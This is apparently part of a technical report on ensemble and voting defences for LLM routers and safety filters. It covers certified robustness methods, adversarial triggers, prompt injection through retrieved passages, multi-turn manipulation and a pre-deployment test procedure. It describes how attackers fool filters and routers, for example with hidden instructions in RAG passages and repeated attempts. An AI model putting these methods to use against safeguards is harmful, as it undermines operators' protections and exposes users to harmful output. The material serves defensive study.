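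Attackers can probably adapt to this system too. Outside experts found attacks that worked across all the questions on the version with two exchange classifiers, although they needed automated tools and considerable effort. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that nobody had yet found such an attack on the version with the probe. But Cunningham and colleagues do not report a test in which attackers could see the scores of both the probe and the classifier. That kind of feedback helped Nasr and colleagues defeat other detectors.

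### Whether different evidence helps

A probe will probably add more protection than another text classifier. An attacker who disguises a request needs the filter to miss its meaning but the language model to understand it, since otherwise the answer will be useless. The same disguise may also get past a second text classifier. A probe reads the activations of the model that has to understand the request, so the attacker must hide the meaning from the probe while keeping it clear to the model. Anthropic argues that this makes probes harder to fool, but a model could still represent a request in a way that the probe does not classify as harmful.

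Reading the answer as well as the prompt can also reduce a filter's false alarms. Wang and colleagues tested the filter WildGuard on prompts alone and on prompts together with answers. Attack success was similar (14.3% and 15.8%), but the false-alarm rate on harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious fell from over 10% to under 5%. False alarms limit how many filters an operator can put in a chain, so a filter that raises fewer leaves more room for others.

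The failure of Anthropic's separate filters shows that giving filters different evidence is not enough if each one judges its part alone. When the harm is clear only from the prompt and answer together, at least one filter has to read both.

Routers have fewer options because they act before there is an answer to check. A router could use a probe, but only if some language model had already processed the query. If the weak model did this, the operator would pay for that step even on queries that then went to the strong model.

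## When does a vote come with a proof?

A vote comes with a proof when an attack can change only a limited number of votes and the winning option leads by more than twice that number. Routers that all read the same query cannot meet this condition, because a trigger in the query reaches every one of them. Researchers have obtained proofs by giving each voter a different part of the evidence, or by having one classifier vote on many altered copies of an input. These proofs cover only attacks of a stated kind and size, and most of the designs lower accuracy on inputs that haven't been attacked.

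### How large a lead is safe

Suppose the winning option has a votes, the runner-up has b, and an attack can change at most r votes. Each changed vote takes at most one vote from the winner and gives at most one to a rival. After the attack the winner still has at least a − r votes, and no rival has more than b + r. The winner therefore stays ahead whenever a − r > b + r, which is the same as

a − b > 2r.

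In a 7-to-2 vote, the winner leads by 5. Changing any two votes leaves the winner ahead by at least 5 to 4, but changing three can reverse the result to 4 to 5. If an attack can change r votes and the lead is exactly 2r, the attack can force a tie, and the tie rule then decides the outcome.

A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a decision. Unlike the earlier formulas for the probability that a majority fails, it needs no assumption about how often voters fail or whether they fail together. It also covers attacks within those limits that nobody has invented yet. But a certified decision may still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of inputs that a system decides both correctly and with a certificate.

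The hard part is justifying a value for r. When n routers read the same query, a trigger reaches all of them, so without further knowledge r equals n. The lead is at most n, when all the routers agree, so it can never exceed 2r, which is 2n.

Testing nine very different routers can't prove that no trigger will fool more than two of them, because experiments only measure how often known attacks succeed. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) made this criticism of earlier diverse ensembles, whose developers had tested them against existing attacks but hadn't certified them. To prove that r is small, a designer has to restrict what each voter sees.

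### Separate shares of the training data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, did this for poisoning, an attack that tampers with a classifier's training data. Their method has three steps:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k shares, using only the content of the example. For images, they added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by k.
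2. A separate classifier learns from each share.
3. All k classifiers vote on each new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

Inserting or removing one example affects one share, and so at most one vote. Altering an example counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one share and the new version may enter another. The assignment rule must depend only on the example itself. If it used an example's position in a list, one insertion could move every later example to a different share and affect every voter. Training must also be exactly repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sorted the examples in each share and fixed the random seed.

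The table gives accuracy without an attack, in percent. The last column shows how many insertions or removals the system can provably withstand while still labelling at least half of the test images correctly.

| Images | Shares | One voter | Vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0 | 95.9 | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5 | 93.4 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
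| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,000 | 23.2 | 44.5 | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9 | 89.2 | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6 | 55.9 | 4 |

More shares mean more voters and potentially larger leads, but each voter learns from fewer examples. With 3,000 shares, each digit classifier saw about 20 images and was right only half the time. The vote was still 93.4% accurate because the wrong votes were spread over the nine other digits. The CIFAR-10 photographs are harder to learn, so splitting them further lowered accuracy and the certified limit. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier of Ilyas and colleagues reached 95.3%, about 25 points more than the best vote here. They used a different network, so splitting may not explain all of the difference.

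The loss is much smaller when the attacker can change only the labels. Each voter can then learn from all the images without their labels, and use the labels only from its own share. With 1,000 shares of CIFAR-10, this version classified 89.0% of images correctly, and the vote on at least half of the images could provably withstand 392 changed labels.

Later work suggests that the basic trade-off is hard to avoid. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by assigning each example to several voters in a fixed pattern. Relying on an unproven conjecture, *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both methods come within a constant factor of the best possible protection if they use the most data-efficient learner.

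Partitioning could help an operator whose router learns from public votes, since some of those votes may be dishonest. It does not protect against the triggers discussed so far, which work even on routers whose training data has not been poisoned. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers patterns added to an input later, but only if those patterns would fail without poisoned training data.

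### Separate retrieved passages

Each voter can also receive its own part of the input. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search engine finds passages relevant to a question and a language model answers from them. An attacker who controls one web page may be able to control the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defence called RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers.

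For multiple-choice questions, the answers are combined by a plain vote. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and the attacker can insert one, which pushes the lowest-ranked genuine passage off the list. The proof uses only the votes from the nine genuine passages that are sure to remain. If six support one option and three support another, the attacker's vote makes the result 6 to 4 at worst. The lead among the remaining votes has to exceed only r, the number of passages the attacker can insert, instead of 2r, because the displaced passages are already left out of the count.

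Free-form answers are harder to count, since "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. Xiang and colleagues tried two solutions:

- The keyword method extracts the keywords from each separate answer, counting each at most once per answer. It keeps those that appear often enough and asks the model to answer the question from these keywords alone. One malicious passage can raise any keyword's count by at most one. Some keywords are therefore certain to stay and others certain to drop out. For the few in between, the proof tries every combination and records the worst resulting answer.
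- The token method builds one answer word by word. At each step, the model gives a probability for every possible next token based on each passage, and the system adds these probabilities up. A malicious passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, so a large enough lead is safe.

The table gives results for Llama 2 7B with ten passages. In the last column, one of the ten is malicious. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for biographies, which a language model graded from 0 to 100.

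| Task and method | Ordinary system, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, vote | 79 | 78 | 69 |
| RealtimeQA short answers, keywords | 61 | 64 | 34 |
| RealtimeQA short answers, tokens | 61 | 61 | 31 |
| Natural Questions short answers, keywords | 57 | 56 | 31 |
| Natural Questions short answers, tokens | 57 | 53 | 36 |
| Biographies, keywords | 72 | 62 | 46 |
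| Biographies, tokens | 72 | 62 | 42 |

Splitting barely lowered scores on questions with short answers, but lowered them by about ten points on biographies, which probably benefit more from having several passages available at once. A different setting of the token method brought the biography score back to 71 but lowered the certified score to about 39. Each question set had only 100 questions, and there were only 50 biographies, so differences of a few points mean little.

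Certified accuracy is a minimum, so accuracy under an actual attack may be higher. On RealtimeQA, instructions hidden in a passage made the ordinary Llama 2 system give the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time, compared with 12% for the keyword method. The keyword method still answered 64% correctly under this attack. Its accuracy under the worst possible attack with one passage is therefore at least the certified 34% and at most 64%.

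The operator can put several passages in each group, which usually improves ordinary answers but leaves fewer votes. With Mistral 7B, another language model, the token method scored seven points below the ordinary system on RealtimeQA. Using groups of three passages removed that loss but lowered certified accuracy. RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long per query as the ordinary system.

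The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker controls five of the ten passages. Xiang and colleagues also did not test questions that require combining facts from several passages, where answering from each passage separately is likely to work less well. The proof also assumes that the attacker controls passages but not the question. A trigger in the question would reach the model every time it answered, just as it reaches every router.

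### Removing parts of a prompt

When the whole prompt is suspect, a defence can check shortened versions of it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) does this with a safety filter and calls the method erase-and-check. To guard against a trigger at the end of a prompt, the system removes one token from the end, then two, and so on up to a limit d. The filter checks the full prompt and every shortened version, and the system blocks the prompt if the filter finds any of them harmful.

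In the proof, an attacker adds a trigger of at most d tokens to a harmful request, so one of the shortened versions is the original request. If the filter classifies that request as harmful, the system blocks the triggered prompt, whatever the trigger contains. The system's certified accuracy on harmful prompts is therefore at least the filter's ordinary accuracy on the same prompts without triggers.

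| Filter | Harmful prompts blocked, certified | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, given written instructions | 92% | 97% |
| DistilBERT, a small model trained for the task | 100% | 98% |

These figures are for triggers of up to 20 tokens at the end of the prompt. Without the erasing step, an automated search found 20-token triggers that made the DistilBERT filter pass every harmful prompt. The 100% figure comes from only 120 test prompts, though, drawn from the same collection as the training prompts.

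A majority vote over the same versions would give a much weaker guarantee. With d = 10 and a six-token trigger, the filter checks 11 versions. Six of them still contain part of the trigger, so an attacker who makes the filter pass all six wins the majority. Kumar and colleagues prove that a majority rule cannot certify a trigger longer than d/2 tokens. In practice the limit is often lower, because a request that has lost its last few words may no longer be harmful, in which case the filter correctly passes it.

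Rejecting a prompt when any version of it is judged harmful causes more false alarms. If the filter had a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each version of a harmless prompt, independently of the others, 21 checks would flag about 2% of harmless prompts. If the trigger could be anywhere in a 60-token prompt, the system would need about 1,000 checks, which would flag 63%. Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by training DistilBERT to recognise fragments of harmless prompts as harmless. But their harmless prompts were short, innocuous questions written by ChatGPT, so false alarms could be more common on real traffic.

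Scattered triggers take the most computation to rule out. If up to six extra tokens could be anywhere in a 20-token prompt, the filter must check 60,460 versions. In the tests, the average time per prompt with DistilBERT rose from 0.32 seconds for two scattered tokens to 28 seconds for six. A faster variant checks a random 30% of the versions. It caught over 90% of the triggered prompts in a test with triggers at the end, but it has no guarantee.

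The proof covers only the addition of up to d tokens, so it doesn't apply if an attacker rewrites the harmful request or uses a longer trigger. It also doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter misses even without a trigger, which were 8% of the harmful prompts with Llama 2.

A router could use the same idea against attackers who try to raise costs by putting a trigger in front of easy queries. The operator would send a query to the strong model only if the full query and every version with up to d tokens missing from the front scored above the threshold. An easy query that scores below the threshold on its own would go to the weak model even with a trigger of up to d tokens in front of it. But so would some hard queries that look easy without their first words. The rule would also help an attacker who wants to reach the weak model, since one low-scoring version would be enough. Kumar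 and colleagues did not test routers, so it is unclear how much this would lower answer quality.

### Voting on noisy copies of one input

Randomised smoothing has one classifier vote many times. It makes copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and takes the label that the classifier gives most often. An attack on the image reaches every copy. But if the attacker's change is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the attacked image have almost the same distribution as those of the original, so the attack can change only a limited share of the votes.

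Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, restate the standard theorem, which Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019. If a share p of the noisy copies receives the winning label, and p is more than one half, no change smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which is 0 at p = 0.5 and grows as p approaches 1. R is a straight-line distance calculated over all the pixel values. With σ = 0.5, the safe distance is 0.13 if 60% of the copies agree, 0.50 if 84% agree and 1.0 if 97.7% agree. As in the vote-gap rule, a larger lead withstands a larger attack.

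Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the system estimates it. Horváth and colleagues used 100 copies to identify the likely winner and another 100,000 to find a value that p almost certainly exceeds. The resulting certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If the estimate does not show that p is above one half, the system declines to answer.

An ensemble can increase p by reacting more steadily to noise. Horváth and colleagues averaged the scores of several networks and applied the noise vote to the combined classifier. Averaging divides the variance caused by noise by the effective number of networks. The earlier formula gives this number if ρ is the correlation between the networks' reactions to noise. With ρ = 0.3, ten networks reduce the variance to 37% of its original value, and adding more cannot reduce it below 30%.

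The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. The middle columns show certified accuracy, in percent, for changes up to each distance. The column for distance 0 corresponds to ordinary accuracy.

| Training | Networks | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Average certified distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With noisy images | 1 | 65.8 | 42.2 | 22.0 | 0.535 |
| With noisy images | 10 | 69.0 | 49.8 | 29.8 | 0.648 |
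| Also rewards consistent labels | 1 | 63.2 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 0.708 |
| Also rewards consistent labels | 10 | 65.0 | 49.4 | 38.6 | 0.756 |
| Adversarial training | 1 | 52.6 | 46.0 | 37.2 | 0.707 |
| Adversarial training | 10 | 52.4 | 45.8 | 38.8 | 0.730 |

Combining ten networks increased the average certified distance by 21% with the simplest training, but by only 7% and 3% with the better methods. Improving the training of a single network increased it more, by 32%. In the experiments on hardened voters, combining models that were already robust also gave only a modest gain. The noise also reduces accuracy, and even the best of these classifiers labels only 69% of images correctly when there is no attack.

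The ten networks had the same design and differed only in their random starting points. Ravikumar and colleagues had found that such copies share most of their weaknesses, but here the ensemble is used to average out the networks' chance reactions to noise. The limit on what an attacker can do comes from the noise vote.

In another ICLR 2022 paper, Zhuolin Yang and colleagues studied which ensembles have the strongest certificates. According to *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022), they derived two conditions: the members' gradients should be diverse, and the ensemble should be confident in its correct answers. Their training method rewards both. It takes a lot of computation because it starts with fully trained networks and trains them for as long again, and it needs extra memory for the gradients.

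### Why limits for images do not carry over to text

A smoothing certificate for images covers changes to the pixel values up to a certain distance. Text has no obvious equivalent, because no token is 0.1 units away from "cat". *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) gives this as the reason the usual noise does not suit language models. It adds that random changes must not damage the fixed template that separates instructions from user text in a chat system.

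The attacker's change is also much larger than the small change image certificates assume. Kumar and colleagues point out that a trigger can be longer than the request it accompanies.

Random deletion can replace noise, but long triggers then become a problem. Suppose the system deletes each token in each copy of a query with probability 0.9. A trigger of t tokens has no effect on a copy if all t are deleted, which happens with probability 0.9ᵗ. A guaranteed majority requires more than half of the copies to be unaffected. This is possible for six tokens (0.9⁶ = 0.53) but not for seven (0.9⁷ = 0.48), and with six, almost all of the unaffected copies must also vote correctly. The triggers that Shafran and colleagues tested for transfer had 10 to 50 tokens. By this argument, withstanding 20 would require deleting about 97% of the tokens, which leaves roughly one word of a 30-word query.

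The number of noisy copies is another obstacle. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that certificates usually require tens to hundreds of thousands of them per input, which is impractical for large models, and studies how much protection remains with fewer. Even the BERT router, at 0.04 seconds per decision, would take more than an hour to make 100,000 decisions in sequence.

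### Recent certificates for language models

Several projects in 2025 and 2026 tried to adapt smoothing to text. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses random deletion at an adjustable rate, and *CluCERT* (2025) combines smoothing with a denoising step. The 2026 framework for jailbreaks removes random parts of the prompt instead of adding noise.

SmoothLLM randomly changes some of the characters in each of several copies of a prompt, then takes a majority vote on whether the model's answers are harmful. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the defence's chance of success as the earlier formula for independent voters, with p replaced by α, the probability that one altered copy fails to produce a harmful answer. Independence is a much safer assumption here than for separate routers, because the system draws the random changes to each copy independently. With 11 copies, the defence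 succeeds 98.8% of the time at α = 0.8 but only 25% of the time at α = 0.4, where adding more copies would lower the success rate.

The certificate therefore depends on α, which the attacker can influence. To calculate α, SmoothLLM assumes that a trigger stops working once at least k of its characters have changed. This is plausible for gibberish tuned character by character, but less so for readable triggers, whose meaning can survive a few spelling mistakes. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) uses a weaker assumption, which allows a small probability ε that the trigger still works, and estimates the limits from data. The result is more realistic but holds only for attacks that resemble those data.

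*Towards Realistic Guarantees* also treats conversations as a separate threat, citing research in which psychological manipulation over several turns raised attack success by up to 32 percentage points. A limit on the characters added to one prompt does not cover this, because each message may look ordinary. The paper also mentions experiments in which language models gave up correct answers under pressure from other models. If voters can see one another's answers, an attacker who changes one vote may change several, so r can no longer safely be set to the number of voters the attacker reaches directly.

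## Which voting rule should be used, and how should it be tested?

The best voting rule depends on which wrong decision would do the most harm, because a rule that makes one wrong decision harder to force makes the opposite one easier. Honest users also lose some good answers under rules that require agreement, and running several routers uses up part of what routing saves. Few operators can get a robustness certificate, so most will have to test the defence by attacking the whole group under the voting rule it uses and comparing the results with those for its best single member.

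### What each rule costs attackers and honest users

Suppose an operator runs five safety filters. Each wrongly flags 2% of benign inputs and misses 40% of attacks, and their errors are independent.

| The system blocks an input if | Filters the attacker must fool | Attacks that get through (%) | Honest inputs blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any filter flags it (veto) | All five | 1.0 | 9.6 |
| At least three flag it (majority) | Three | 31.7 | 0.008 |
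| One filter, drawn at random, flags it | The one drawn | 40 | 2 |
| All five flag it (unanimity) | Any one | 92.2 | Almost none |

The 9.6% is 1 − 0.98⁵, since a benign input has to pass all five filters. Without independence, the rate could be as low as 2%, if all the false alarms fall on the same inputs, or as high as 10%, if none of them coincide. To bring the total down to 2%, the operator would have to cut each filter's false-alarm rate to about 0.4%, and the looser thresholds would let more attacks through.

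The table is unfair to the majority rule because it uses the same filter thresholds for every rule. A majority blocks so few honest inputs that the operator could make each filter much stricter. Even if each filter flagged 10% of honest inputs, the majority would block only 0.9%. A fair comparison sets the thresholds so that every rule blocks the same share of honest inputs.

### Why a router's protection depends on direction

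With readable triggers on the GSM8K mathematics problems, cost attacks succeeded against the four RouteLLM routers between 41% and 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also measured forced downgrades, in which a trigger sends a query to the weak model. These succeeded 39% of the time against the BERT classifier, 77% against matrix factorisation, 18% against similarity-weighted ranking and 30% against the fine-tuned language model.

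The next table applies four rules to these rates. It again assumes independent failures and four routers that originally decided against the attacker.

| Rule | Routers to fool to raise costs | Success (%) | Routers to fool to force a downgrade | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model only if all four choose it | Four | 18 | One | 92 |
| Majority, ties to the weak model | Three | 63 | Two | 55 |
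| One router drawn at random | The one drawn | 68 | The one drawn | 41 |
| Strong model if any router chooses it | One | Over 99 | Four | 2 |

Requiring unanimity before using the strong model gives the best protection against rising costs and the worst against downgrades. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, the 18% would rise to 41% and the 2% to 18%. However the failures overlapped, each rule would remain weak against one kind of attack. Under unanimity, downgrades would succeed at least 77% of the time, because matrix factorisation alone fails that often. If any single router can call the strong model, attacks that raise costs would succeed at least 90% of the time.

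An operator who is worried about both attacks could use different rules for different queries. For example, a query that a safety filter flags could go to the strong model on a single vote, while all other queries would need four votes. The attacker would then have a reason to fool the filter as well.

Requiring unanimity also hurts honest users. All four routers agreed that about 30% of Zhang and colleagues' ordinary questions were hard and that another 30% were easy. Each router alone would send half of the questions to the strong model, but a unanimity rule would send only about 30%. About two fifths of the questions that a single router rates as hard would therefore go to the weak model. If any router could call the strong model, that model would handle about 70% of questions, which is 40% more calls than with one router. The operator could lower the thresholds to compensate for unanimity,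 but a cost attack can cross lower thresholds more easily.

### Random choice and repeated attempts

If the system picks one voter at random, with equal chances, the attack success rate is the average of the voters' individual rates, however their failures overlap. Random selection can't beat the best voter, but it avoids the losses that a majority vote suffers when most voters are easy to fool. It also reduces accuracy for honest users only a little. Mahmood and colleagues chose at random between a transformer and a convolutional network and kept 98.2% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, close to what either network achieved alone.

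The main weakness of picking one voter at random is that an attacker can try repeatedly. If a triggered query fools two of five voters, each try succeeds with probability 0.4. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, after three independent tries and over 99% after ten. A majority vote of the same five voters would resist every time, because the other three are never fooled. Retries matter most when the attacker wants one harmful answer and can tell when it arrives. If the attacker wants to raise costs, the average success rate matters more.

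The operator could limit retries by secretly assigning each customer a fixed voter, although an attacker could open more accounts. Retrying also doesn't help the attacker if a trigger fools all the voters on 40% of queries and none on the rest, but the attack would then succeed on 40% of queries under a majority vote too.

*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) treats the choice as a game in which the defender randomly draws a group of models and a way of combining them, and the attacker picks an attack. For example, one trigger might fool router A 90% of the time and router B 20%, while another fools A 10% of the time and B 80%. An attacker who knows which router is in use can succeed at least 80% of the time. If the operator instead picks a router at random for each query, using A three times in seven on average and B otherwise, each trigger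 succeeds 50% of the time. The benefit disappears if the attacker finds a third trigger that fools both routers 80% of the time.

*MULDEF* (Srisakaokul, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested random choice with families of up to five image classifiers, training each new one to resist attacks made on the earlier ones. Choosing a classifier at random for each image improved accuracy under attack by 22–74%, but the families were designed to resist attacks made on one member at a time.

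*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) shows that an unsuitable attack can make random choice look safer than it is. Choosing randomly between two hardened networks was about 15 percentage points more robust than using one when tested with the usual attack, but less robust when tested with an attack designed for random choice.

The usual attack follows the average of the two networks' gradients, which may fool neither network. Suppose the gradients are perpendicular, the attacker can make a change of length 1, and fooling a network takes a change of at least 0.9 along its own gradient. Following the average moves the image only 0.71 along each gradient, so both networks resist. Following either gradient alone fools that network, so the attack succeeds on half of the draws. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack adjusts the change to fool one network at a time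 and keeps each adjustment only if the pair's expected accuracy does not rise.

### Abstaining when voters disagree

Some systems accept a decision only if every voter agrees and otherwise refuse to decide. An attacker then has to push an input across the region where the voters disagree, called a buffer zone or barrier zone, until they all agree on a different decision.

*Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification* (Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea against attackers who had all the training data and unlimited queries but not the trained parameters. Attacks succeeded less than 11% of the time, but accuracy on ordinary images fell by 11 to 18 percentage points. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), each classifier in this defence first applied its own secret transformation to the image. Classifiers that differed only in design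 had not been secure enough.

To weigh the two losses together, the 2019 paper uses the total drop in accuracy,

δ = γ + (p − γ)α,

where p is the accuracy of the undefended system on ordinary inputs, γ is the accuracy that the defence costs, and α is the attack success rate. Suppose p is 90%, γ is 15 points and α is 10%. Accuracy under attack is then 75% × 0.9 = 67.5%, so δ is 22.5 points. If attacks on the undefended system succeed 80% of the time, its accuracy under attack is 18% and its δ is 72 points.

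The defence looks like an easy choice here because δ is calculated as if every input were an attack. If only a share s of inputs are attacks, the undefended system's accuracy is 0.90 − 0.72s and the defended system's is 0.75 − 0.075s. The defence gives more correct results only when s is above about 23%. Below that, using it makes sense only if the operator considers a successful attack much worse than an ordinary mistake.

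*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. US elections have not fully adopted such classifiers. The attackers did not know the classifiers' design or parameters. In one test on digital images, an attack that used only the classifiers' output labels left each of two classifiers right about half the time. A barrier-zone system, which required the same two classifiers to agree, scored 100% in seven of eight tests on digital and printed images and 99.8% in the other. Groups of two to six classifiers also scored 100% against the label-only attack.

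The study gives no refusal rate for ordinary ballots, but its other figures allow an estimate. It reports 100% accuracy for the pair on 10,652 ordinary images, although one member mislabelled 0.39% of them on its own and the other 0.71%. The two cannot agree on the right answer when either is wrong, so the 100% must leave out refusals. If they never mislabelled the same image, the pair refused about 1.1% of the images, or 117. An election office could have people check those ballots.

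The attack results should also be read with care, because Acharya and colleagues do not make clear whether the attack searched for images that would fool the whole group or reused images made for single classifiers. They also do not state how many attacked images the system refused, which matters because an attacker who only wanted ballots rejected would need to fool just one classifier. They conclude that no defence they tested was completely robust.

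Barrier zones reject few ordinary inputs here because reading a bubble is easy and the classifiers almost always agree. Routers disagree far more often. In Zhang and colleagues' counts, at least one of the four routers disagreed with the others on 40% of ordinary questions. A routing system also has to send each query somewhere, and sending every disputed query to the weak model is the same as requiring unanimity for the strong one. Abstention is a separate option only if the operator has a third way to handle the query, such as a slower and more reliable check.

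### What a vote costs to run

Zhang and colleagues report running times of 0.04, 0.21, 1.66 and 8.00 seconds for the four routers and 0.009 seconds for RerouteGuard, which show how much time each arrangement would take.

| Arrangement | Delay per query (seconds) | Total running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier alone | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| BERT classifier and detector, in sequence | 0.05 | 0.05 |
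| One of the four routers at random | 2.48 on average | 2.48 on average |
| Three fastest routers in parallel | 1.66 | 1.91 |
| All four in parallel | 8.00 | 9.91 |
| All four in sequence | 9.91 | 9.91 |

Leaving out the slowest router would cut the delay by almost four fifths and avoid ties. The operator could save more by running the two fastest routers first. If they agreed, they would settle a vote of three after 0.25 seconds, and the third would run only if they disagreed. However, an attacker could then tell from the delay that the first two had disagreed.

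Ensembles of image classifiers can also require extra computation. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes one that gains robustness but uses four times the computation of a single network.

These costs have to be small compared with what routing saves. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimated saving of $1.86 billion a year from GPT-5's router, and Shafran and colleagues report that one commercial service claims to cut costs by up to 98%. But a vote against cost attacks protects only the part of this saving that attacks would wipe out. Suppose a strong-model call costs one cent more than a weak-model call, and 2% of all queries are easy ones with a trigger. A vote that lowers the attack's success rate by 50 percentage points saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.01 cents per query. Running the extra routers must cost less than that, even before counting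 the delay and any worse answers for honest users.

A limit on each customer's use of the strong model may be cheaper. Shafran and colleagues suggest looking for users whose queries go to that model abnormally often. Suppose half of a customer's queries normally go to the strong model. With a limit of 60 strong-model calls per 100 queries, a cost attack could add at most ten calls, however well the trigger worked. Without the limit, it could add 50. The limit would also affect honest customers with unusually hard questions, and an attacker could spread queries over several accounts. A limit shared by all customers would protect the budget, but an attacker could use it up and leave honest customers with the weak model.

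Usage limits don't protect against forced downgrades. If the danger is harmful answers, strengthening the weak model's safeguards is the more direct remedy.

### A test before deployment

Before testing, the operator should write down the highest acceptable success rate for each kind of attack and the largest acceptable loss for honest users. Setting these limits afterwards would make it too easy to accept whatever the test found. The test has seven steps, and the result of any one of them can be a reason not to deploy.

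1. Fix the rule, including how it resolves ties, and set the thresholds so that the group uses the strong model as often as the router it would replace. Measure answer quality, refusals and delay on ordinary traffic. Stop if any of these is beyond its limit, because good results against attacks would not make up for it.

2. Run the same triggered inputs on every voter. Include triggers made on each voter, triggers made on outside systems and readable triggers. Testing each voter only with its own triggers can miss weaknesses: in the ballot study, one classifier resisted every query-based attack made on it once the images had been printed and scanned, but misread 1% of the printed images made for another. Stop if each of three voters fails on more than half of the inputs, since their majority must then fail on more than a quarter of them, however the failures overlap.

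3. Count how many voters each input fools, and apply the voting rule to those counts. An average is not enough. Suppose attacks fool two of five voters on average. If every attack fools exactly two, the majority never fails, but if two thirds of the attacks fool three voters and the rest fool none, it fails 67% of the time. The diversity score that Srisakaokul and colleagues use, one minus the average share of models fooled, is 0.6 in both cases. They also plot how many models each attack fools, which is more useful for a vote. Stop if the group's failure rate is above the limit.

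4. Compare the vote with its best single voter on the same inputs, after using separate data to decide which voter is best. Only the inputs on which the two differ matter. If the vote alone is right on 12 inputs and the single voter alone on 5, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 14% of the time. Stop unless the vote is clearly better, and use the single voter instead.

5. Attack the group with its rule known. With three voters and a majority rule, search for triggers against all three together, against each pair, and against one voter at a time. Check the search on a group made of three copies of a router that is known to be easy to fool, where it should succeed as often as it does on one copy. Stop if any search succeeds more often than the limit allows. If the joint search does worse than triggers made for a single voter, the search is faulty, and the operator should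 repair it before drawing any conclusion.

6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for each aim: raising costs, lowering answer quality, reaching weaker safeguards and, if the system can abstain, causing refusals. Combined results can hide a complete failure. In the ballot study, half of the test images were blank bubbles and half were filled, and many classifiers were right on exactly 50% under attack. That is what would happen if the attack always worked on one kind and never on the other. Stop if any one aim is above its limit, even if the average is acceptable.

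7. Calculate how high the true success rate could be. If an attack fails in all of n independent trials, the upper limit u of a 95% confidence interval satisfies (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, which makes u about 3/n. No successes in 100 trials therefore still allow a rate of about 3%, and it takes about 300 trials to get the limit down to 1%. Stop if this upper limit is above the acceptable rate, even if the measured rate is zero.

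The calculation in step 7 depends on what counts as an independent trial. If a trigger tends to work on nearly every query or on none, as happened with the commercial router OpenRouter, ten triggers tried on 100 queries each are not 1,000 independent trials. If all ten fail, up to 26% of the triggers made by the same method could still work, and an attacker needs only one of them. This 26% limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. The operator has to repeat the test after changing a voter, a threshold or the voting rule.
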